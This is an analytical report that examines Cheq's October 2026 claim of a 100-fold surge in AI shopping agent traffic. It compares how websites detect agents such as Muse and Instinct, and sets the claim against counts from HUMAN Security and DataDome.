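# Cheq's report of a 100-fold surge in AI shopping agent traffic, October 2026

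## What Cheq reported in October 2026

An AI shopping agent is software that uses an AI model to browse online shops for a person, and may also fill a cart and pay. Two consumer agents, Instinct from a San Francisco startup and Muse from Meta, came out within two weeks of each other in late summer 2026. In *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, published by the news site Semafor on 16 October, Angelo (2026) reported that Cheq, a cybersecurity company that verifies AI shopping agents, had recorded a 100-fold surge in "agentic traffic" over a 45-day period after the release of agents like Instinct and Muse. Agents still made up a small part of total traffic.

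Agentic traffic means the visits or requests that AI agents make to websites while acting for a user. It includes agents that book campsites or cancel subscriptions as well as those that compare television prices. The distinction matters for Instinct because travel makes up more than half of its transactions, according to its founder's figures in *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale*, a profile in the Italian newspaper Libero Quotidiano. Cheq's customers are not all shops either. Semafor's *The tech behind agentic commerce* named Dell, Heineken and the University of Virginia among them. Agent visits to shops may therefore have grown by more than a hundredfold, or by much less.

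Semafor's sentence gives the 100-fold increase and the 45-day period, but not the start and end dates, the unit Cheq counted, the number of visits at the start and end, or the sites where Cheq counted them. Cheq does not appear to have published these details itself.

The growth figure could differ by a factor of ten depending on whether it counts requests or sessions. A request is one message from a browser or program to a website, such as a page load. A session is a run of requests by one visitor, which analysts count as a single visit. One errand can produce hundreds of requests. Suppose ten times as many people send out agents, and each agent opens ten times as many pages per visit as before. Requests would then rise 100-fold but sessions only tenfold, and a company could fairly describe either increase as growth in agentic traffic.

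There is no standard way to measure bot traffic. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Fortune (2026) that companies use different methods and that no single provider can see the whole web. Their results therefore differ. Cloudflare, an internet security company that millions of websites use, says bots overtook people in June 2026, while the French technology group Thales says this happened in 2023.

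### Four kinds of AI traffic

Suppose someone wants to buy a tent. Long before that, crawlers have visited the camping shop's website. A crawler is a program that collects web pages in bulk, for example to train an AI model or build a search index, and no customer sent it. The shopper may then ask ChatGPT for advice and click a link to the shop in the answer. That visit is an AI referral because the AI provided the link, but the visitor is a person.

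She might instead use an assistant inside her own browser, such as the Claude extension for Chrome, and watch as it reads pages and fills in boxes. Human and machine clicks then alternate within one session, and whoever counts the visit has to classify it as one or the other. Or she could message Muse, and the agent would work alone on a computer in Meta's cloud, with nobody looking at the shop's page.

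Published figures for "AI traffic" can refer to almost any of these. The software company Adobe, whose counts the press quotes every holiday season, uses the term for shoppers who click links from AI services, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). The bot-protection company DataDome includes crawlers in its total for "AI agent traffic", which came to nearly 25 billion requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to Pogorelec's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Agentic browsers, meaning browsers that an agent operates, made 58.2 million requests in September, well under 1% of the monthly average of about 8 billion.

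Cheq's figure is almost certainly one of the narrow counts. Crawlers were already so common in August that anyone with a website would probably have noticed a hundredfold increase in six weeks, and DataDome's broad total rose by only 41.5% over the quarter. A kind of visit can multiply by 100 that fast only if it was rare to begin with. It is harder to guess whether Cheq also counts people who browse with help from an assistant. Including them would raise the starting level and make a hundredfold rise more surprising.

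The count would leave out much of the way people shop with AI. In Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), the independent commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman said that most consumers use AI to discover products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves. Those who reach the shop through a link are referrals. If an agent browsed the shop first, the shop receives two visits, one from the agent and one from the customer, and at most one sale.

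### What Cheq sells

Guy Tytunovich founded Cheq in 2016 and still runs it. The company sells software that sorts a website's visitors into people, bots and agents. According to Semafor, it tells them apart partly by how they click through the site and what device they use. Customers can then treat each kind differently, for instance by giving agents plain text instead of the colours, buttons and photographs a person would see.

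On 17 June 2026 Cheq launched Agent Intent, a product for this market. It identifies the type of visitor and who is behind it, judges what the visitor wants, and lets the site's owner decide how to respond. In the launch announcement, Cheq (2026) claimed to have more than 15,000 client companies and a network that observes over 6 billion signals a day on 3 million websites and apps. A day earlier, in a press release about a rating by the research firm Forrester, Cheq (2026) had described the same 6 billion as "authenticated user activities", which sounds narrower.

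It is unclear whether the October figure comes from this whole network. Three million sites and apps would be 200 per client, so the network probably reaches well beyond the pages where clients pay Cheq to tell agents from people. If the 100-fold rise comes only from Agent Intent clients, part of it could come from new clients turning the product on during the autumn, unless Cheq held the set of sites constant. The count can also rise with no change in visits if the detector starts recognising a new agent.

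Cheq gains from news of a surge. Forrester's evaluation compared eight vendors of bot and agent management software, all of which can sell more easily if retailers believe that agents are arriving in large numbers. In June, Tytunovich was already predicting that every brand would soon meet "a flood of traffic that is neither human nor simple automation". Vendors can appeal to two concerns, since a shop may fear both fraudulent agents and turning away an agent that represents a paying customer. Semafor's article on Cheq's business described both concerns and included a forecast that agents could handle up to $5 trillion in retail transactions by 2030.

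Cheq's commercial interest doesn't make the number false. Cheq can see agents arrive, and Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* reported that HUMAN Security, another company in the same trade, counted about eight times as many agent requests in October as in August. The commercial interest matters more for which figure Cheq chose to publicize. A company that tracks many categories of traffic over many periods can choose which figure to give a reporter, and the steepest increase makes the best story. In June, Cheq had announced a much smaller increase of nearly 70% over the year in automated and invalid traffic, while human traffic was roughly flat. Both figures can be correct, because automated and invalid traffic is a large, old category and agents were a tiny new one.

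Cheq's figures have made headlines before. After one Super Bowl, it classed nearly 76% of the advertising traffic from X as invalid, compared with 2% or less for Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. MediaPost's *When Cheq CEO Sat Down With X's Elon Musk* noted that this was the traffic "that Cheq viewed", and the 100-fold figure should be qualified in the same way.

### Muse and Instinct

Meta's 8 September announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), presents Muse as a personal agent that anyone can use without technical experience. People message it as they would a friend, in the Muse app or WhatsApp. It can open a browser, fill out forms and book travel, and it checks with its user before sending an email or buying anything. It can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe that creates a single-use card number to keep the real card details hidden.

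Meta built Muse to keep working after a person closes the app and to come back when something changes. A person waiting for a price to drop might check it twice a week, but an agent can check as often as its design allows, so a modest number of users can generate a lot of traffic.

People could sign up for Muse on its website on the first day, with availability starting in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026). Pogorelec gives 22 September as the date of full availability. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 902,000 downloads in the first six days, according to The Business Times' *Meta's new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) noted that Muse passed ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's App Store ten days after launch. Downloads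 reached 2.5 million by 21 September and 3.4 million a few days later, according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Tops 3.4 Million Downloads and Hits No. 1*.

These estimates vary. Gulf News' *Meta's new AI agent hits 2.8 million downloads in just 12 days* reported that Apptopia, a competitor of Sensor Tower, estimated 2.8 million downloads in the United States and Canada after only 12 days. Download counts also exclude people who use Muse only through WhatsApp, and they include people who installed the app but never gave it a job. Some jobs would have failed anyway, because Amazon had blocked Muse from shopping on its site, as the company confirmed to CBS News for *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit, as AI commerce starts*.

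Instinct's launch is harder to date. Noah Shinn, a former researcher at the AI firm Sierra, registered its maker, Spear Street Technology, in California in April 2026. When Heath (2026), a technology newsletter writer, described Instinct, it had a waiting list but had not been officially announced. Venture capitalists were using the agent by early August. One of them, Sarah Guo, wrote on X that month that it had handled restaurant bookings, marathon registrations, campsites and various purchases, according to *Investitori su poludjeli za ovim AI asistentom* in Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition. Shinn introduced Instinct publicly on 26 August, and it was still open by invitation only in mid-October.

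Users text or call Instinct, and it works through their accounts and devices. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* lists email, messaging, calendars, location and screen data among its sources. Shinn's team trained its model to operate a phone and a computer as a person does, so Instinct can use websites that offer no special connection for software, and its activity looks like ordinary browsing to those sites.

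Dotson (2026) reported in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* that Instinct was worth $2.5 billion at the end of August and $10 billion on 28 September, when it raised another $1 billion. Shinn has said that transactions are running at close to $1 billion a year and growing by 10% a day. Libero Quotidiano pointed out that the company has not explained how it calculates the annual figure or published its number of users.

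### Where the 45 days can fall

A 45-day window that had closed by the time Semafor published on 16 October cannot have begun with Muse's launch. It must have begun by 1 September, a week before the launch.

The 45-day period could have begun with Instinct, which Shinn announced on 26 August. It would then have ended on 10 October, leaving Cheq most of a week to prepare the figure and pass it on. Muse would have been on the market for the last 32 days of the period and fully available for the last 18. This is a guess, though, and Cheq may have just used the latest 45 days in its records.

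Measuring Muse's effect on web traffic requires a baseline from before Muse existed, so the early start is not a flaw. But it also means that some of the rise may have come before Muse, and that "following the release" is imprecise for at least one of the two products.

Steady growth of 100-fold in 45 days is about 10.8% a day, or a doubling roughly every 6.8 days. Shinn's 10% a day would give 73-fold growth over the same period. The two rates are similar but not directly comparable, because Shinn's figure is for transactions and Instinct's growth raises total agent traffic only in proportion to its share of that traffic. If Instinct made 1% of agent visits at the start and visits by other agents stayed constant, 73-fold growth in Instinct's visits would raise the total by 72%.

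The problem with Muse is different. It had no public users before September, so its growth from zero can't be expressed as a multiple. Its visits can contribute to a figure like 100x only if they are counted together with those of older agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet. If those older agents made 1,000 visits a day across Cheq's network and stayed at that level, newer agents would have to add 99,000 a day for the total to grow 100-fold.

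The size of the increase also depends on what Cheq compared. "Over a 45-day period" could mean that traffic on the last day was 100 times that on the first, or that traffic over the whole period was 100 times that of the previous 45 days. The second would be a far larger increase. If traffic was flat beforehand and then grew by a constant percentage each day, reaching 100 times its first-day level on the last day, the period's total would be only about 20 times the previous one.

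### What a hundredfold rise does to the share

If agents make 100 of the million daily visits to a group of websites, their share is 0.01%. A 100-fold increase brings them to 10,000 visits, which is still only about 1% of the total. With all other traffic held constant, their final share depends entirely on their starting share, as the calculation below shows for several cases.

| Agents' share of visits before | Share after 100-fold growth |
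|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50.3% |

Angelo's remark that agents remain a small part of the total therefore limits how common they could have been at the start. Had they made up even 1% of visits then, they would now make more visits than everyone else. If the total means visits and "small" means less than 5%, agents accounted for fewer than about one visit in 1,900 when the 45 days began.

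## How websites identify AI agents

If agents made fewer than one in 1,900 visits when Cheq's 45-day period began, Cheq's software had to find them among far more human visitors. Such software can use five kinds of evidence: the name in each request, the network address it came from, the browser's technical features, the visitor's behaviour and, for some agents, a cryptographic signature. Muse is useful for comparing these kinds of evidence because several security companies have examined it and reported different findings.

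### How Muse reaches a shop

Meta gives each user's Muse agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, where it operates a browser. Sentinel, a second program on the same machine, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Users can read a full log of what their agent has done. Shops can't see any of this. When someone asks Muse to find hiking boots, the shop's server communicates with the browser in the data centre, not with the customer's phone.

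Muse can also buy things without filling in the shop's forms. On launch day the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected its code and found three checkout modes, which PPC Land described. In browser mode, Muse types card details into the shop's form. The other two modes exchange structured data with Shopify or Stripe. Kaziukėnas thought the Shopify mode most likely used a commerce protocol, an agreed format that gives agents access to a shop's catalogue and checkout. Muse can also look up products in Shopify's catalogue instead of browsing for them.

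These connections affect any count of agents, because much detection software relies on code that runs inside a web page. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) pointed out that requests to a shop's software interfaces may never run that code. A company that looks for agents only on web pages would miss part of what Muse does, and would miss more as more shops connect.

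### Names and network addresses

Each request carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or program sending it. Many crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, use their own names, so a website can count them by searching its logs. Muse looks like Chrome, according to data from the security company Arkose Labs reported in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026). This may not be meant as a disguise, because websites often adapt their pages to the visitor's browser. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an agent may present itself as Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome, so that pages display properly.

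Even a string that does name an agent proves very little, because anyone can put any name in it.

The network address shows whose network a request came from, such as a home internet provider or a cloud company. In a sample of Muse traffic, DataDome found that 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content delivery networks, Pogorelec reported. Human shoppers rarely connect from a data centre, so such an address is a good reason to suspect automation.

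A cloud company's IP address is weaker evidence that the visitor is Muse, because cloud companies rent machines and addresses to many customers and the ranges change over time. Cloudflare's *Forget IPs* adds that one address may serve many people who use the same VPN, a service that routes its customers' traffic through its own servers. The address also can't distinguish a customer from an agent running on the customer's own computer, such as the Claude extension for Chrome, because both send requests from the same home network.

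### The browser's fingerprint

A website can collect many details about a browser before anyone clicks anything. To set up an encrypted connection, the browser first sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the list's contents and order vary between programs. Once the page loads, its code can read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Security companies combine such details into a "fingerprint" and compare it with those of known browsers and bots.

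*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent six AI agents, along with older scraping and automation tools, to nine decoy websites between January and May 2026. By combining network, request and browser details, the researchers could distinguish all six agents from people and from one another without studying behaviour. Agents that tried to hide often became easier to detect. However, the data on human visitors came from the researchers' own machines, and a shop's customers use a much wider mix of devices.

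Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, got a weaker result from browser features alone. They had seven agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a decoy site, with 1,000 trials for each agent, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. Some cloud agents stood out. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. But three agents that ran on the testers' own computers, including Claude for Chrome, sometimes had identical browser fingerprints, because the fingerprint mostly reflected the computer.

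Using browser features alone, Wang and colleagues' classifier scored 0.82 out of a possible 1 on F1, a measure that combines how often its labels are right with how many of the cases of each kind it finds. Most of its mistakes confused one agent with another. They found no fingerprints that agents and people shared, but the students had brought their own computers, and Wang and colleagues warn against expecting such a clean separation elsewhere. An agent on a customer's laptop will tend to have that laptop's fonts and screen size.

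Neither study included Muse, which came out later. Fingerprint, a company that sells device identification, says in its guide *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* that Muse alters its browser fingerprint and suppresses the usual signs of automation. The company says it can recognise Muse anyway.

The security company Cequence found a sign of automation in how quickly visitors' browsers updated, which a single fingerprint doesn't show. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* described new automated traffic on a telecom carrier's websites, which began the day after "a major consumer platform" launched a personal agent in September. The article doesn't name the agent, but the description fits Muse. The visitors looked like ordinary desktop browsers until a new browser version came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, while the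 automated traffic went from almost none to around 98% on the new version in about 48 hours.

A company that manages thousands of cloud browsers can update them all at once, while people update their browsers at different times. A simultaneous update across many visitors is therefore strong evidence of a single operator. The evidence is weaker for any individual visit, because many ordinary customers also update in the first two days after a release. Once the other customers have updated, the clue disappears until the next release.

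### How an agent behaves on the page

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, behaviour separated agents from people far better than browser features did. The students moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to what they were about to click. The agents also entered text differently, with some pasting whole entries and others pressing keys only a few milliseconds apart. A classifier that used only behaviour scored 0.9994.

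The classifier achieved that near-perfect score on tasks it had already seen in training. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser features raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. Real shops vary more than the three pages on a decoy site, so the lower scores probably better reflect how well a detector would work on an unfamiliar site using behaviour alone.

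Logan Thomas, a data scientist at Fullstory, which records how visitors use websites, ran a smaller test on Muse itself. In *Muse is here. Can you see what it's doing on your site?*, Thomas describes asking the agent to buy bananas and oranges for a children's football team from a mock shop. Fullstory's existing signals for identifying agents by name did not fire. A signal for unusual mouse activity fired on seven of the eight pages Muse visited, but it also fired in 1,017,795 other sessions that day, because people often leave the mouse still while they read.

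Whole visits were more informative than single pages. Muse moved the mouse only 12 times across the eight pages and never in a curve, whereas people typically made hundreds of curved movements on one page. About 60% of people's pauses lasted between a tenth of a second and two seconds, roughly the time it takes to read a label or choose a button, compared with about half that share for agents. Thomas used only about 25 sessions and labelled them by hand, so the test shows that a method might work but can't establish an error rate.

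Older detectors are also limited because they were designed to choose only between "human" and "bot". *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested three such classifiers, which misidentified between 30.0% and 39.1% of AI agents as human. Adding a third category for agents eliminated these errors. The useful differences came from how automation software generates clicks and keystrokes, and had little to do with the AI model's processing time. All the agents in the study used the same kind of automation software, so the result may not apply to Instinct, whose makers trained it to operate a phone or computer as a person would.

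Identifying an agent doesn't show whether it is a threat. Arkose found that 96.8% of Instinct sessions looked medium or high risk because the agent used techniques that attackers often use, but Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack. An assistant checking an order can at first look like a thief trying to get into an account, though the rest of the visit usually makes the difference clearer.

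Cheq uses the term "hybrid sessions" for visits that a person and an agent share. Two companies could detect the same clicks in these sessions and still report different totals.

### What a signature can prove

Web Bot Auth lets agents identify themselves without relying on a name that anyone can copy. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google have since developed it within the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They published a working draft on 1 September 2026.

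The method uses a pair of cryptographic keys, and Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes it in three steps. First, the agent's operator publishes one key at a web address, such as one on muse.ai. Second, the operator signs the agent's requests with the other key, which it keeps private. Third, the website fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. An impostor can copy the agent's name and the address of its public key, but can't sign a new request without the private key.

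According to Meunier and Major's draft, a valid signature establishes that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the message, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A third party who obtained a signed request might be able to resend it before the signature expired. A shop could use the signature to link muse.ai to a visit, but not to confirm that the customer wanted the boots.

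Signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign. A count of signed requests would contain few false alarms but could miss most of the agents. In Arkose's data from July to September, 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate carried no verified identity, so a count limited to verified agents would have found only about one in 43. Arkose collected the data from banking, gaming, technology and travel sites, and the share could differ at shops. The real share of unverified agents may also be higher, because Arkose's total leaves out the unsigned agents it failed to recognise.

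Fingerprint's software can recognise Muse without a signature. It can report "high" confidence that a visitor is Muse and still list the agent's identity as "unknown", because Muse has supplied nothing that proves it. For this reason alone, Fingerprint also classes Muse as a "bad" bot, so a customer's chart of bad bots could include visits Muse makes to shop for people.

### Why accounts of Muse differ

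Companies have given conflicting accounts of whether Muse signs its requests. Cequence reported unsigned requests arriving through a consumer VPN, and Arkose, in its data for July to September, listed Muse among the legitimate agents that don't identify themselves. Fingerprint still described Muse as unverifiable in early October. But according to Search Engine Journal, HUMAN Security's report on October's traffic partly credited digital signatures for the company's success in verifying Muse.

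One possible explanation is that Meta started signing Muse's requests in October, or extended signing to more of them, after the other companies had collected their evidence. HUMAN has not said what share of Muse's requests it verified by signature, so its account would be consistent with even a small share being signed.

On 10 November, DataDome found that half of Muse's requests on its network were signed and half were not, so dates can't explain the difference. Muse's signing keys had moved from meta.com to muse.ai between 7 and 9 November. Some of its machines may not have finished the change, or Meta may sign only certain kinds of requests. Meta doesn't seem to have published anything that settles the question.

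The move could have distorted counts. Under the draft standard, an operator can replace a key at the same web address and keep its identity, but moving to a new address creates a new identity. A website that accepted only signatures linked to meta.com would have stopped verifying Muse in November, and its count of verified Muse visits would have fallen to zero even though people were still using the agent.

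Cequence reported that Muse's requests came through a VPN, while DataDome reported that they came from cloud networks. The two companies were watching at overlapping times in September and could have been describing the same kind of request, because cloud providers often maintain the address ranges that VPNs use, as Cloudflare noted. DataDome's 99.3% figure also covers only traffic it had already recognised as Muse. If its software used cloud addresses to help identify Muse, it would have been less likely to count Muse visits from other networks.

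### Visits under an agent's name

Websites can also mistake other traffic for AI agents. During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced errors. Cequence concluded that attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk.

In one week, an attack on a single website produced about one and a half times as many visits from fake AI agents as Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries, Help Net Security reported. Counting agents by name alone would have given about two and a half times the true number of agent visits that week.

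Cequence found bots using AI agents' names while searching websites for passwords, keys and administration pages. Their visits, which could easily pass for agent traffic, rose nearly 50-fold, from fewer than 30 a day in May to a peak of around 1,450 a day in mid-October, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the visits that claimed to come from Perplexity's agents, 63% were this kind of probing.

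DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* gave a far lower figure for Perplexity in February 2026, finding that almost 2.4% of requests naming the company's crawler, PerplexityBot, were false. The two percentages don't really conflict, because DataDome counted individual requests, which a genuine crawler sends in large numbers, while Cequence counted visits by agents on its own customers' sites. DataDome also recorded 16.4 million requests that falsely named Meta-ExternalAgent, the crawler that collects training data for Meta. When its researchers used false agent names to visit roughly 700,000 popular websites, most of the sites let them in as normal.

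Cheq probably does not count agents by name alone. It advertises that its software checks whether the identity an agent presents "matches reality", and customers pay Cheq partly to spot impostors. The software's accuracy is harder to judge from outside.

### How detection errors change a growth figure

Cheq's website advertises a false positive rate below 0.009%, without defining the rate or describing a test. The same page claims more than 6 trillion signals a day, a thousand times the 6 billion in Cheq's June announcement, which is a reason for some caution about its figures. The rate could mean the share of human visits that the software wrongly labels as agents. That would be fewer than 90 errors per million human visits, which is low for most purposes, but when agents are rare, those errors could make up a large share of the visits labeled as agents.

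Suppose a group of websites receives a million human visits and 100 agent visits a day. The software detects all 100 agent visits but mislabels 90 human visits as agent visits, so it reports 190, nearly half of them wrong. If agent visits then rise 100-fold to 10,000 and everything else stays the same, the software reports 10,090, only 53 times the earlier count. For the reported count to grow 100-fold, from 190 to 19,000, true agent visits would have to grow 189-fold.

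A steady number of false positives makes growth look smaller than it is. If Cheq's actual false positive rate were 0.001%, it would make ten errors a day, and the same surge would appear as 91-fold growth. If the advertised rate means the share of visitors flagged as agents who are actually people, the errors would barely affect the result.

A company that misses many agents at first can later overstate their growth. If it recognises only a tenth of agent visits, it counts 100 when there are 1,000 a day. If the true number rises to 10,000 a day over the next 45 days, and the company improves its software until it recognises every visit, it will report a 100-fold increase, although agent visits have grown only tenfold.

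Both effects fit into one formula. If *A* is the number of agent visits, *r* the share of them that the software recognises, *H* the number of human visits and *f* the share of those it mislabels, then:

Reported agent visits = *r* × *A* + *f* × *H*

When false positives are negligible, the reported growth equals the true growth multiplied by the factor by which *r* changed. Laboratory results for older detectors suggest that this factor is less than ten. The classifiers in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* already caught 61% to 70% of agents, so an upgrade that caught the rest would make true growth of 61- to 70-fold look like 100-fold.

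Tools that depend on agents identifying themselves start with a lower count. Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free bot controls on their seven agents, and the controls fully blocked only one. If all seven were equally common, switching from those controls to a detector that recognised every agent would multiply the count by seven. The change can be even larger for a new agent, because a detector may miss it entirely until the company adds a rule for it.

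Detectors can also get worse at recognising agents. Fullstory's *Agent Observability in the Age of Undercover AI Shoppers. Game On* recounts that the company's count of Muse visits dropped sharply around 16 October because its software no longer recognised the agent, although people were still using it. A company that keeps the original session records can correct for such changes by running the same version of its detector on the beginning and end of the period. Cheq does not appear to have said whether it did this for the 45 days.

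## What other companies' traffic counts show

Cheq has not published its method, so the best check on its figure is what other companies recorded in the same weeks. HUMAN Security and DataDome both recorded much smaller growth in agent traffic in September and October 2026, roughly five- to elevenfold depending on the dates compared.

HUMAN, DataDome and Cequence all sell software that identifies agents, so, like Cheq, they have an interest in news of a surge, and their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence. But HUMAN also publishes declines. PPC Land reported a dip in May 2026, and the July edition of HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) recorded another. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports a figure from Meta, which does not sell such software. Meta said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its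 agent, Muse, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. That would be around 2.5 million daily users, up from no public users six weeks earlier.

### HUMAN's eightfold rise

HUMAN Security counts requests on the websites and apps it protects, excluding crawlers. Search Engine Journal reported that HUMAN's October total was about eight times August's and 2.6 times September's, which puts September at about three times August. August was already a record month, with agent traffic up 27%, according to the August edition of HUMAN's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026).

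HUMAN also publishes each agent's share of the total. Multiplying these shares by the growth in the total shows how much each agent contributed. This table sets total agent requests in August to 100.

| Agent | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | 0 | 472 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 20 | 127 |
| Codex (browser and Chrome extension) | 7 | 112 |
| Comet | 41 | 29 |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 22 | 28 |
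| All others | 10 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 800 |

Muse accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, and OpenAI's products for nearly all the rest. Without Muse, HUMAN's count would still have more than tripled in two months. Some of that growth probably has little to do with shopping, because Codex is OpenAI's software-engineering agent and HUMAN describes Codex's browser as a tool for developers.

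Instinct, the other agent Semafor mentions, is not among the agents that Search Engine Journal names. Those agents made 97.5% of October's requests, so Instinct made at most 2.5%, unless HUMAN failed to recognise it. Either is possible. Instinct was still invitation-only, which could have kept its traffic low, and it browses much as a person does, so HUMAN may have missed it. If Cheq recognises Instinct and HUMAN does not, Cheq's count would include growth that HUMAN's lacks.

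The increase was somewhat larger at e-commerce sites. They received 46% of agent requests in August and about 60% in October, so requests to them rose roughly tenfold.

### DataDome's count and the arrival of Muse

DataDome's network covers more than 400 companies. Its closest category to Cheq's is "agentic browsers". Pogorelec reported that these made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September, about 4.7 times as many. Without Muse, the September figure was 38.7 million, about three times August's.

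The monthly total understates the level agent traffic had reached by the end of September. DataDome detected Muse only on the last nine days of the month, according to Rijo. Muse made about 19.5 million requests in those nine days, or 2.2 million a day. DataDome counted 29.1 million between 22 September and 3 October, so Muse averaged about 3.2 million a day in the first three days of October.

The other agentic browsers averaged 1.3 million requests a day in September. If that average held, the daily total was nearly nine times August's in late September and 11 times in early October. The same data can therefore show a nearly fivefold or an 11-fold increase, depending on whether someone compares whole months or picks the latest days.

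People had downloaded Muse 2.5 million times by 21 September, so it had probably visited some of DataDome's customers' websites before DataDome began to count it. The start date of DataDome's count may reflect Muse's full release on 22 September, a new detection rule, or both.

### Muse's share of agent traffic

Published figures for Muse's share of agent traffic range from 33% to 72%. The lowest is DataDome's for September, which compares nine days of Muse traffic with a full month of traffic from other agents. Muse's share for those nine days alone would be about 63% if the other agents' traffic was steady all month.

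HUMAN's highest figure, 72%, was an average of daily shares that it published on 28 September without giving the dates. Muse made about 40% of the requests HUMAN counted in all of September and 59% in October. The 72% and the 40% can both be right if most of Muse's September requests came in a short stretch late in the month. If the other agents' traffic was spread evenly over September, Muse's total for the month was enough for a 72% share on only about eight days.

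In HUMAN's data, Muse's requests nearly quadrupled from September to October. But if September had only about eight days of heavy Muse use, daily requests to HUMAN's customers may have jumped in late September and then hardly changed. DataDome's figures show Muse traffic still growing in the first three days of October, so the levelling off may have come later, or only on HUMAN's network.

HUMAN expected Muse's share to be higher during the holiday sales, at nearly 70%, according to NYSE's *New Study Shows AI Agent Traffic to Soar During Cyber Week* (2026), a market update published on Black Friday.

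### The growth rates on one scale

Growth over a year and growth over six weeks are easier to compare as doubling times, the number of days traffic would take to double if it grew by the same percentage every day. For monthly totals, the calculation below counts the days from the middle of one month to the middle of the other. The last column shows how much traffic would grow in 45 days at each rate.

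| Count | Reported growth | Doubling time | Growth in 45 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheq, 45 days in 2026 | 100-fold | 6.8 days | 100-fold |
| DataDome, August to September 2026 | 4.7-fold | 14 days | 9.7-fold |
| DataDome without Muse, same months | 3.1-fold | 19 days | 5.3-fold |
| HUMAN, August to October 2026 | 8-fold | 20 days | 4.6-fold |
| HUMAN, September to October 2026 | 2.6-fold | 22 days | 4.1-fold |

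The last column probably understates HUMAN's growth, because it assumes the growth was steady. If Cheq's 45 days ran from 26 August to 10 October, they included the whole jump in late September, and HUMAN's growth over the same dates could have been close to the full eightfold. DataDome's daily figures suggest about 11-fold growth, and Cheq's 100-fold figure is still around ten times as large as either.

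Download estimates offer a rough check from outside the security industry. Sensor Tower's estimates for Muse rose from 902,000 in the first six days to 10 million in the United States within 40 days, which Rijo also cites. That is an 11-fold rise in 34 days, or a doubling about every ten days. Muse's downloads started from almost nothing but still grew more slowly than Cheq's figure for agents as a whole. Traffic may grow faster than downloads, though, if each user sends agents on more errands over time.

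HUMAN forecast a larger increase than Cheq reported, but over a longer period. According to NYSE, HUMAN expected agent traffic during Cyber Week, the days around Thanksgiving, Black Friday and Cyber Monday, to be 150 times its level a year earlier. Spread over a year, that is a doubling about every 50 days. The forecast also suggests that Cheq's growth rate didn't last. Cheq's 100-fold rise took 45 days, and another 45 days at that rate, ending around 24 November, would have brought traffic to 10,000 times its level in late August.

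### How a hundredfold and an eightfold rise can both be right

HUMAN averages over whole months while Cheq compares two points in time, but averaging doesn't hide enough growth to explain the gap between their figures. If traffic on HUMAN's network had been flat until 26 August, grown steadily to 100 times that level by 10 October, and stayed there, October's average would have been about 84 times August's. HUMAN reported that it was eight times August's, so there was no lasting hundredfold rise on its network.

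Cheq may have used a peak day. *Tracking Agentic Commerce Through Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (Levine, Edwards and Elias, 2025) reports that agent traffic to shops on HUMAN's network on the busiest day of the 2025 sales weekend was 144.7% above its average for 21 to 26 November, or about 2.4 times that average. A similar peak in October 2026 would make an eightfold rise look like a 20-fold one. The article's own summary gives the 144.7% as growth for the entire five-day weekend, so a peak-day figure can easily be misreported as the figure for a whole period.

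Cheq's definition of an agent could matter more. In August, nearly two-thirds of the agent requests HUMAN saw came from Comet and the Claude extension, which people run in a browser on their own computers. A company that treats those visits as human, or as shared between a human and a machine, would count far fewer agent requests in August. ChatGPT Agent and Muse, which both work in the cloud, made 19.8% of agent requests in August and 74.9% in October, when the total was eight times as large. A count limited to these two would therefore have grown 30-fold. Comparing an ordinary August day with a peak October day, again using the 2025 ratio, would raise that to more than 70-fold.

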